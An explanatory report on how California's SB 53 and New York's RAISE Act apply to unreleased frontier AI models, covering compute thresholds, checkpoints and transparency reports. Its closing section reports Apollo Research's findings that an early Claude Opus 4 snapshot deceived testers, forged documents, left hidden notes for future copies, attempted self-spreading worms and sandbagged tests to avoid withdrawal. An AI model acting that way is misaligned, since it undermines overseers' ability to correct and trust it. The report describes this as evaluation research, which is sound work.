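# Whether California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act reach frontier models that are never deployed

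## What do the two laws require of AI developers?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models, which both laws define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Developers must describe the models they release and report certain serious incidents to the state, and the biggest companies must also publish how they manage the worst risks. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before training or releasing a model.

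A company can train a frontier model and never release it. Its staff may use the model for months or abandon it after a week of tests. Whether the two laws apply to such a model depends on what triggers each duty.

### How the laws came about

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Governor's Office called it the first law of its kind in the country and said it filled a gap left by the federal government (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it the week it was signed as a new baseline for transparency.

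New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, in quite different words from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that the legislature pass a set of agreed amendments. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained that the bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She had proposed replacing it with California's exact wording, and legislators then bargained some stricter provisions back in, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

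The New York State Legislature repealed the main article of the December law and replaced it with a new one, mostly copied from California's law. From here on, "RAISE" refers to the new article. The definitions that matter most for unreleased models are nearly word-for-word the same in both states, which makes the laws much easier to compare.

### From training run to customer

To train a large model, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, code and other data. Thousands of chips process it for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output). During this training run, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can go back if the hardware fails or the training goes wrong. Each checkpoint is also a model that somebody could load and run.

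After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model. This further training is usually shorter and teaches the model to follow instructions, turn down some requests or carry out long tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Testers then measure what the model can do and what harm it might do. Staff may start using it for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Releasing the model to customers is the last step, and the developer may never take it.

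Many versions of a model are never deployed. Developers compare checkpoints, fine-tune several variants of one base model, and keep the best. They may stop a training run because the results are disappointing or another project needs the chips. A finished model may be too weak to sell, too expensive to run, or too dangerous to release.

Traces of this process show in the wording of the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which distinguishes the "original training run" from later fine-tuning and has separate phrases for "unreleased model weights" and for models that a company uses "extensively internally". Neither state's law sorts models into stages, however. To work out which duties apply when, it helps to have five:

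1. A run stopped early. The developer began training, perhaps saved some checkpoints, and gave up before the end.
2. A finished model, tested and shelved. It went through the developer's own evaluations and then into storage.
3. A model used only by staff. It does real work, but only inside the company.
4. A model lent to outside evaluators, for instance a safety-testing group that looks for dangerous abilities before the developer decides about release.
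5. A model offered to customers, whether a few selected ones or the general public.

A model can skip some of the five, and it can stop at any of them. Here, an "abandoned" model is a model or checkpoint that its developer drops without ever releasing it to customers. The term covers stopped runs and shelved models, but also a model that a company retires after its staff have relied on it for half a year.

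### What it means to "deploy" a model

Under both laws, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The one exception is access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, which is not deployment. Engineers often use the word more broadly, to mean putting a model to work anywhere, including on their own company's systems.

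Only a model offered to customers meets this definition. A stopped run or a shelved model goes to nobody outside the company. A staff-only model is heavily used, but only by the developer's own people, who are not a third party on any ordinary reading. Outside evaluators clearly are a third party, but the exception applies because they have the model in order to evaluate it. It also applies to a contractor who helps to fine-tune the model. Quite a few outsiders can therefore have access to a frontier model before its developer has "deployed" it.

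Giving one selected customer early access is enough to meet the definition, which sets no minimum number of recipients and requires neither payment nor a public announcement.

It is sometimes unclear whether a developer has deployed a model. Suppose a bank gets a model months before release, uses it for its own work and sends back comments. The developer has deployed the model if the bank's work is the main purpose, even if the comments are useful, but probably has not if the trial is mainly meant to find faults. Calling the program a "test" should not decide the question, because the wording refers to the primary purpose. It is also unclear whether a developer deploys a model by sharing it with another company under the same parent, because both laws define "affiliate" but use the word only for adding up revenue, and neither defines "third party".

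### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Almost every duty in the two laws refers to catastrophic risk, and the threshold is high. The risk has to be foreseeable and material, and it has to concern a single incident in which a frontier model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The model must also do one of three things:

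- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both laws exclude some risks. Information does not count if people could find it in much the same form outside a foundation model (the laws' term for a general-purpose model). Lawful federal government activity does not count either, nor does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Property can be intangible, which matters for data and software, but a fall in the value of a company's equity is not property damage.

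The definition of catastrophic risk reaches unreleased models because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the first three can happen without a release. A shelved model may pose a catastrophic risk through storage alone if a thief could steal its weights and use them to develop weapons. A model used only by staff would pose one through use if it could, unsupervised, break into other companies' systems and destroy $2 billion worth of data. If the worst foreseeable outcome of that break-in were $40 million of damage and no injuries, the risk would fall outside the definition, whether or not the model was released.

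### The duties

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Others apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in combined revenue with their affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

The table lists the five main duties. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies a model's release, and the "system card" that many developers already publish can serve as one. Critical safety incidents are four kinds of serious event, including death or injury caused by losing control of a model.

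| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer; review at least yearly, and publication of material changes within 30 days | The public, on the developer's website |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Deploying a frontier model that is new or substantially modified | The public, on the developer's website |
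| Send an internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; due every three months unless another schedule applies | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: an office in the Department of Financial Services. Confidential in both |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | California: discovery, with 15 days to report. New York: a determination or reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, with 72 hours to report | The same two offices; where there is imminent danger to life, also a suitable authority within 24 hours |
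| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers, on catastrophic risk and how they manage it; large ones also on following their framework | Making such a statement, unless in good faith and reasonable | No filing |

Only the transparency report depends on deployment. The other four duties can apply to a company that has never deployed its newest model, although how much they then require is a separate question. The internal-use summary, for example, depends on what counts as "internal use", which neither legislature defined. Staff who write code with a model every day are plainly using it, but it is much less clear whether a developer "uses" a model that it tests for two weeks and then shelves.

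The frameworks and transparency reports required in the two states cover the same topics, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* slightly overstates the match in wording by calling them identical. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. The bill's sponsors counted the extra detail as a gain, along with the 72-hour deadline and the higher fines, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The states also differ on when a large developer can replace the three-month schedule for the internal-use summary with another reasonable one. California only requires the developer to inform the state in writing, while New York requires the office's agreement.

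New York's law also imposes a duty that California's does not. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. Because this rule covers development, a large frontier developer that trains a frontier model in New York must file even if it never releases anything. The statement must give the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, but the statute does not require it to include anything about the models.

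### Who enforces them, and from when

In California, the reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its web page for the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for both incident reports and internal-use summaries. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation.

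New York's counterpart to Cal OES is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Hochul proposed in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026). DIGIT can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements, and fine a company $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false. The attorney general again enforces the larger penalties. The penalty section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026), allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and gives private citizens no right to sue.

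In both states, the attorney general can seek these penalties for the same four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden statement, not reporting an incident, and not following one's own framework. Both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that has trained a frontier model must still produce transparency and incident reports, but neither clause provides a fine for failing to do so. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, given the $500 million threshold. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, though neither law specifies how to count violations.

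New York's duties are not yet in force. The whole article takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). DIGIT has opened registration for large developers, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Only California's law applies to anything a developer did with an unreleased model during 2026. California may also add to its rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop further AI safety regulations.

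## When does an unreleased model count as a frontier model?

Almost every duty in the two laws concerns frontier models, so the laws mostly don't apply to a model outside that definition. The California Legislature defined a frontier model as a foundation model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and New York copied that test (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system built only to predict protein shapes would not qualify, however much computing power was used to train it.

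This definition does not mention release. A model becomes a frontier model during training, when its cumulative compute passes 10^26 operations, and it remains one even if the developer never releases it.

The threshold is 100 trillion trillion operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, would need about 23 days to reach it. Davis Polk explains that legislators used computing power as a proxy for how sophisticated a model is, and so for how risky it might be. The European Union's AI Act uses a computing threshold ten times lower.

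### Adding up the operations

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The examples below apply this rule to three models that nobody outside the company ever sees.

| Unreleased model | Operations that count | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
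| A run planned for 4×10^26 operations, stopped at 20% | 0.2 × 4×10^26 | 8×10^25 | No |
| A base model given further reinforcement learning | 9×10^25 + 2×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes |
| A large model given a small fine-tune that failed | 3×10^26 + 10^22 | Just over 3×10^26 | Yes |

The stopped run would have passed the threshold at 25% of its planned training. Its planned size doesn't matter, because the definition is in the past tense and counts only the training that took place. The base model crossed the threshold halfway through its reinforcement learning. The failed fine-tune added almost no compute, but its total includes the 3×10^26 operations used to train the model it came from. A developer with one base model of that size could have hundreds of discarded variants in storage, each of which would be a frontier model.

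Disappointing results do not exclude a model from the definition, but a training failure so severe that the model produces only gibberish might. Such a model would be hard to call adaptable to a wide range of tasks, even after 3×10^26 operations.

Some of the counts in the table are less certain than they look. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing often goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, and the rest into adjusting its weights. Both laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes the attempts. But if a developer counted only the adjustments, and these made up a quarter of the table's 2×10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would fall to 9.5×10^25 and the model would no longer be a frontier model.

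If a developer trains a base model with 8.5×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes two copies separately with 10^25 operations each, the total is 1.05×10^26 operations, but training each finished model took only 9.5×10^25. Both models probably stay below the threshold, because the definition concerns the computing used to train a particular model.

Months of testing or internal use add nothing to a model's training compute, because running a model is not training it. Neither law mentions distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. New York's original bill had a distillation clause, according to the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of the two states' texts by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Without such a clause, a model distilled with 5×10^25 operations is not a frontier model, even if it can do most of what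 the much larger original can.

### A company can be covered before its model is

The definition of a frontier developer, by contrast, includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold. A company that starts a run planned for 4×10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day, even though the model it is training will not be a frontier model until a quarter of the way through the run.

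During that first quarter, the company may have few duties in practice. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the company does not have a frontier model yet. The ban on misleading statements likewise concerns catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models.

A lawyer could argue that an unfinished model counts as a frontier model as soon as its developer intends to train it past 10^26 operations. The definition of a developer refers to starting to train "a frontier model", which suggests that a model can have that status before it passes the threshold. The argument that a model counts only after passing the threshold seems stronger, because the legislatures included intention in the definition of a developer but not in the definition of a model, where they could easily have added it.

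Abandoning a run can also change the company's status. A developer must have used enough computing or intend to use it, and a company that abandons a run at 20% hasn't used enough and no longer intends to. If it has no other frontier model and plans none, it apparently stops being a frontier developer, though it would stay covered if its intention were judged as of the day training began. A company that has passed the threshold once permanently counts as one that "has trained" a frontier model, even if it later deletes the model.

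The biggest companies already have frontier models, so they will remain frontier developers whatever happens to the next run. But the size of that run affects which obligations apply to the resulting model. If a large developer stops a run at 8×10^25 operations, the law does not require its framework or internal-use summaries to cover the resulting model, and the developer need not report incidents involving that model.

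California's SB 53 encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the threshold. Its whistleblower rules use the wider term "foundation model," so they also cover these models. If an employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents warned the attorney general about a dangerous model trained with 8×10^25 operations, the company could not lawfully retaliate. This protection applies only if the employer is a frontier developer.

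Who trained the model also matters. If a company downloads another developer's model, trained with 3×10^26 operations, and lightly fine-tunes it for its own staff, the result is a frontier model. But whether the company is a frontier developer depends on the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only a small fraction of the total. It is therefore probably not a frontier developer and owes none of the duties.

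### Is a checkpoint a model of its own?

Neither legislature addressed checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Each checkpoint can be used as a model, but it is unclear whether the laws treat it as a separate model with its own training compute total or just as an earlier state of the finished model.

Suppose the run planned for 4×10^26 operations was completed. The checkpoint saved at 50% took 2×10^26 operations to train, so it is over the threshold whether it counts as a separate model or as an early version of the finished one. The status of checkpoints from the first quarter of the run is uncertain. If each checkpoint is a separate model, the one saved at 20% is not a frontier model, and its theft could never be a critical safety incident, whatever the thief did with it. If it is an early version of the finished model, its theft could be one. The same uncertainty applies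 to the base model of 9×10^25 operations in the table, if the developer keeps a copy from before the reinforcement learning.

The wording gives some support to each view. The rule on transparency reports refers to "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so one model can evidently have several versions. But the rule for adding up computing refers to changes applied to "a preceding foundation model", which treats the earlier and later models as two different things. That phrase is part of the definition of a frontier model, so it is probably the better guide, and it favors giving each checkpoint its own total. California's law must also be construed liberally in line with its purposes, and a court could use that requirement to reach the opposite result. In New York, DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to try to settle the point.

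If a training run stops before reaching the threshold, none of its checkpoints is a frontier model, because there is no finished frontier model for them to be versions of.

### A laboratory that sells nothing

The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, and the $500 million threshold for being large is measured in revenue, which excludes money from investors. A laboratory could raise $10 billion, spend most of it on training and still not qualify as large.

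Such a laboratory would not have to write a frontier AI framework or submit internal-use summaries, and it would have to publish a transparency report only if it deployed a model. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but neither law would fine it for failing to report one, even one that killed someone. California's whistleblower rules would have more force, because they apply to every frontier developer and employees can enforce them in court.

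Safe Superintelligence may be a laboratory of this kind. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that the company had no revenue in February 2025. In July 2026 it made a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia that will raise its computing power by an "order of magnitude", according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Safe Superintelligence had raised about $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, and found that it had produced no model, product or paper. A launch rumored for August did not happen. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 42 percent chance that the company will show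 the public nothing before the end of 2028.

The company has not disclosed how much computing it used for any of its models, so it is not publicly known whether it is a frontier developer. It is one if it has started a training run meant to exceed 10^26 operations. Nothing suggests that it is a large frontier developer. Nvidia's revenue would count toward the $500 million revenue threshold only if Nvidia controlled the company or the two were under common control, but SiliconANGLE describes Nvidia as one of several backers.

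The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a laboratory that made its first sale in March 2027 and took in $2 billion by December would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. Anything it did with unreleased models before then would fall under the lighter rules.

The revenue test was meant to spare small companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a company that has billions of dollars but no customers. New York's original bill would have covered such a company once it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart.

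### Models that never touch New York

New York's law also limits the whole article to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly within the state. As Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, California's law has no such limit.

A released model easily meets the condition, because a product sold across the country will have customers in New York. Whether an unreleased model meets it depends on where the company did the work. If a developer trains a model in a Texas data center, tests it in San Francisco and never releases it, New York's law does not apply to that model, even if it was trained with 10^27 operations and the developer has a large sales office in Manhattan.

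If one engineer in the Manhattan office had helped to fine-tune the model, the law could cover it, because the company would arguably have developed it partly in New York and the law sets no minimum share. The answer is less clear if staff in New York use a model that runs on the servers in Texas. The model may be "operating" only where the chips are, or also where people give it work and receive the results. The law's list of covered activities omits storage, although its definition of catastrophic risk includes it. A company could apparently train a model elsewhere and keep the abandoned weights on a server in Albany without bringing the model under the law.

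Which of the two laws can reach an unreleased model may depend on where its developer operates. Safe Superintelligence has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Unless the company trains or runs its models partly in New York, only California's law can reach them before release.

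New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research consortium. The law defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organization, so a government laboratory training a model for its own use appears to fall outside it.

The duty to file a disclosure statement has the same geographic limit. A large developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model changes owners. Selling the weights of an abandoned model could therefore require a new filing, although the filing would still describe only the company. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed (New York State Legislature, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). The list will show that a company develops, deploys or operates at least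 one frontier model in New York, but not how many it has or whether any are unreleased.

### California's review of the definitions

These definitions may change. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend any updates to the legislature. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, and the state's register of agency reports listed no finished report as of August (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

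The department can only recommend changes, and any change needs a new law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Lawmakers dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The required review also leaves out "deploy" and "internal use", two of the terms that matter most for unreleased models. The law has no definition of "internal use" to review. Separately, in November the state published recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes.

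The review could still fix the revenue problem. The legislature told the department to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies, a term that fairly describes a laboratory with $8 billion from investors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

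The compute threshold is harder to fix because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, argues that efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will eventually miss powerful new models while still covering weak old ones. At that rate, efficiency would rise eightfold in four years. A developer could then use 1.25×10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today, and use it internally without any duty under either law.

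The number of models above the threshold is growing. *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That forecast is consistent with the efficiency argument, because some companies can train more huge models while others learn to do as well with smaller ones.

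Computing power is a practical test because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) defended thresholds as a way to help keep regulation proportionate and narrow, but warned that fixed numbers are especially likely to go out of date. A test based on capabilities would follow the danger more closely, but somebody would have to measure them, and for an unreleased model that would usually be the developer. A law could also use spending as the test. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as the Reason Foundation describes it, has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Such a test could include a laboratory without revenue, and perhaps one that stopped an expensive training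 run early.

California's legislature also told the department to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computing was used to train a released model from its published details and performance. They may not know that an unreleased model exists, and neither law requires its developer to tell the state how many operations were used to train it.

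## Where do the transparency reports stop?

The transparency report is the only one of the five main duties that depends on deployment. In California, a frontier developer must publish one by the time it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. New York will use the same trigger from January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A developer that abandons a model before any third party can use it therefore never has to publish a transparency report about it.

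A developer that never deploys a model does not have to publish a transparency report on it, whatever its reason for abandoning the model. This holds even if a large developer trains a model with 5×10^26 operations and puts it in storage after finding that it gives expert help with biological weapons. If the model were harmless and the developer licensed it to a single insurance company, the developer would have to publish a report by the day the insurer's staff first logged in. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as focused on "deployment-stage obligations", a description that fits the reporting duty better than the rest of the law.

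### What a report contains

Every frontier developer must publish seven things:

- the address of its website;
- a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on using it.

A large frontier developer must also summarize:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, made under its frontier AI framework;
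- the results of those assessments;
- how far outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model.

The seven basic items resemble a product label, and several make sense only for a product. A shelved model, for example, has no release date and no customers to whom conditions of use could apply. None of the seven items covers danger. If Safe Superintelligence released its first model before it had significant revenue, the company could meet the requirement with a single page that didn't mention risk.

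Large developers have some say over when a changed model needs a new report. Their frameworks must explain how they decide, but neither law sets the standard. This discretion matters less for unreleased versions, because even a very large change requires no report until the developer deploys the new version. A company could release a model in March with a full report, train it for three more months, and give the stronger version only to its own staff. The only public report would still be the one from March, which describes a model the staff no longer use.

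### Outsiders who can use a model without a report

Giving outside evaluators access to a model does not trigger a report, because access given mainly for evaluation is not deployment. The number of evaluators, the length of their access and their findings don't change this, so a developer could shelve a model that every evaluator found dangerous without publishing a report.

An evaluator's purpose can change, however. Suppose a safety group finishes its tests and then starts using the model to write its own software. If the developer knows this and leaves the group's access open, it has arguably deployed the model.

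Selling what a model produces is different from giving access to the model. A company could have an unreleased model write a client's software and hand over only the code, without making the model available to anyone. Whether the company has made the model available is less clear if the client sends requests all day and employees merely pass them to the model and return its answers, because the client is then effectively using the model.

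A developer can also keep a very large model to itself and release a smaller one distilled from it. The developer then has to report only on the smaller model. If that model falls below the compute threshold, the developer does not have to publish a report on either.

### A limited release: Gemini 4 Carbon

Early access for selected customers counts as deployment when they use the model for their own purposes. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon this way in autumn 2026. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), the announcement by Google's chief AI architect, presented it on 28 October as the company's strongest model. Access began that week with a subset of cyber defenders, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Google planned to widen access gradually to trusted partners in its Fairwind Program and gave no date for anyone else. On 10 November, Google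 opened the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

Google also took part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release, according to TrustList. That testing alone would not have been deployment, but the defenders' access almost certainly was, because a hospital network that uses Carbon to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own software is not mainly evaluating the model for Google. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as example partners, and describes early access as a way for them to build better defenses. Google had launched the program for "a trusted group of Google Cloud customers, government agencies, and cybersecurity partners", according to its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*.

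If Carbon took more than 10^26 operations to train, California's law required a transparency report by the time the first defender got access, so waiting until 10 November would have been too late.

In the October announcement, Google gave the model's scores on several cybersecurity benchmarks and reported that its success rate on an internal test of writing secure code was double that of Gemini 4 Argon, released two weeks earlier. A blog post can serve as a transparency report if it contains the required information, since neither law prescribes a format. But a company of Google's size must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, and benchmark scores alone don't do that. Google had published a much fuller report for Argon, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which runs to more than 90 pages and includes chapters on weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation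 and loss of control.

It is unclear whether Google published anything comparable for Carbon on time. As of 23 November, Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon. Its newest entry was dated 5 November, so Google had updated the list after the limited release. Google may have published the required summaries elsewhere, so the missing entry does not show that it broke the law. The Argon report could not easily have replaced those summaries, because Google introduced Carbon as its "next frontier model".

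Google had previously published a model card late, when no law required one. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro was out without a card, a week after a spokesperson had described the card as "forthcoming". Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's card weeks after deployment is a violation.

Anthropic published a 244-page *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, for the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the first system card Anthropic had published without making the model available commercially. By November the company was offering a single underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity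 and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

A developer that has published a report can widen access to the model without publishing another, unless it has substantially changed the model. The report that was due when a few defenders got access to Carbon would also have covered its release to the general public.

### Months of staff use

Use by the developer's own staff never triggers a report, however long it lasts. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, has 2,000 of its engineers write code with it every day, and releases it in September. The report is due only at release. If the company instead replaces the model with a better one in August and never releases it, no report is ever due, even though engineers used the model for seven months.

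If the company releases the model, its report may have to cover the months before release. A large developer must summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk made under its framework. The framework has to address internal use, so a February assessment of whether the model could escape the company's control seems to belong in the September report. The state would probably have received a confidential summary months earlier, but the public would have to wait for the release, and the company could redact sensitive details from the report.

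### What a report must include about earlier checkpoints

Developers usually test several checkpoints before choosing one to release, and some of the earlier ones may behave much worse than the one they release. The laws require summaries of assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model", meaning the model the developer is about to deploy. A developer could reasonably conclude that its report can omit every version it dropped. This reading is easier to defend if each checkpoint counts as a separate model, as it seems to under the definition of a frontier model.

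A strict version of this reading, though, would exclude some of the most important tests. Developers often test what a model knows about weapons by using a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests and which customers don't normally get. If only tests of the exact released version counted, a developer could leave its main weapons tests out of the report, which can't be what the legislators wanted.

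No court has ruled on these questions, but under a more sensible reading, the report would include tests of another version whenever the developer relies on them to judge the released one. A bad result from an early checkpoint would then belong in the report if it was the only result for that test. If the developer had repeated the test on the final model and relied on the new result, it could probably leave the old one out.

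The other required summaries give developers a little more reason to mention earlier checkpoints. A developer must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, and could hardly do that honestly without mentioning a group that tested only an early version. But it could leave out what the group found. If the developer committed in its framework to testing during training, it must also summarize the steps it took to meet that commitment for the model.

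The ban on misleading statements helps in some cases. If an outside group warned that a checkpoint might cause a catastrophe, and the developer then wrote that no tester had raised such a concern, that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk. Leaving the warning out is harder to challenge, unless the omission makes something else in the report misleading.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

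The best-known disclosure about an earlier checkpoint predates both laws. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that included Apollo Research's findings about an early checkpoint of Opus 4. Anthropic had hired Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, to find out whether the checkpoint was inclined to commit sabotage and how good it would be at it.

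Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations where deceiving people could help it reach a goal. Most tests included an instruction to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none gave the model the ordinary role of a helpful and honest assistant. Some details were obviously artificial, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co.", which made it hard to tell how often the model would deceive people in real use.

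Apollo reported more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions. It could also deliberately do badly on a test when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. It was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models, which made it less worrying in that respect.

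Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. But the snapshot schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally [within Anthropic] or externally".

Anthropic attributed most of the behavior to a fault it had not yet fixed in the snapshot, which was far too ready to obey harmful instructions. It still found the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 without results from Apollo's tests on that version. It believed the final model behaved about as well as other deployed models, but it based this on its own tests in similar scenarios, so the evidence that the problem was fixed was weaker than the evidence that it had existed.

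The card also covered other early versions. When Anthropic tried to get them to state their goals, the goals they gave ranged from silly ones to ending human civilization. The final model usually gave harmless goals, such as being a helpful chatbot. Willison, who blogs about AI, quoted another passage, in which Anthropic reported that an early checkpoint sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI. It had probably learned this from published research transcripts in its training data.

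Under SB 53, Anthropic could probably have left most of this out. The snapshot was not the model it released, and developers must summarize only the assessments they conduct under their frameworks. Anthropic's safety policy required the tests on weapons and AI research, but Anthropic described its tests for deception and similar behavior as a "first-time pilot assessment". The best argument for including Apollo's findings is that nobody had repeated its tests on the final model. Apollo's view that the snapshot could not cause a catastrophe would not have been a good reason to omit them, because developers must report reassuring results too.

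If Anthropic had instead abandoned Opus 4 on Apollo's advice, SB 53 would not have required a card at all.

### System cards in 2026

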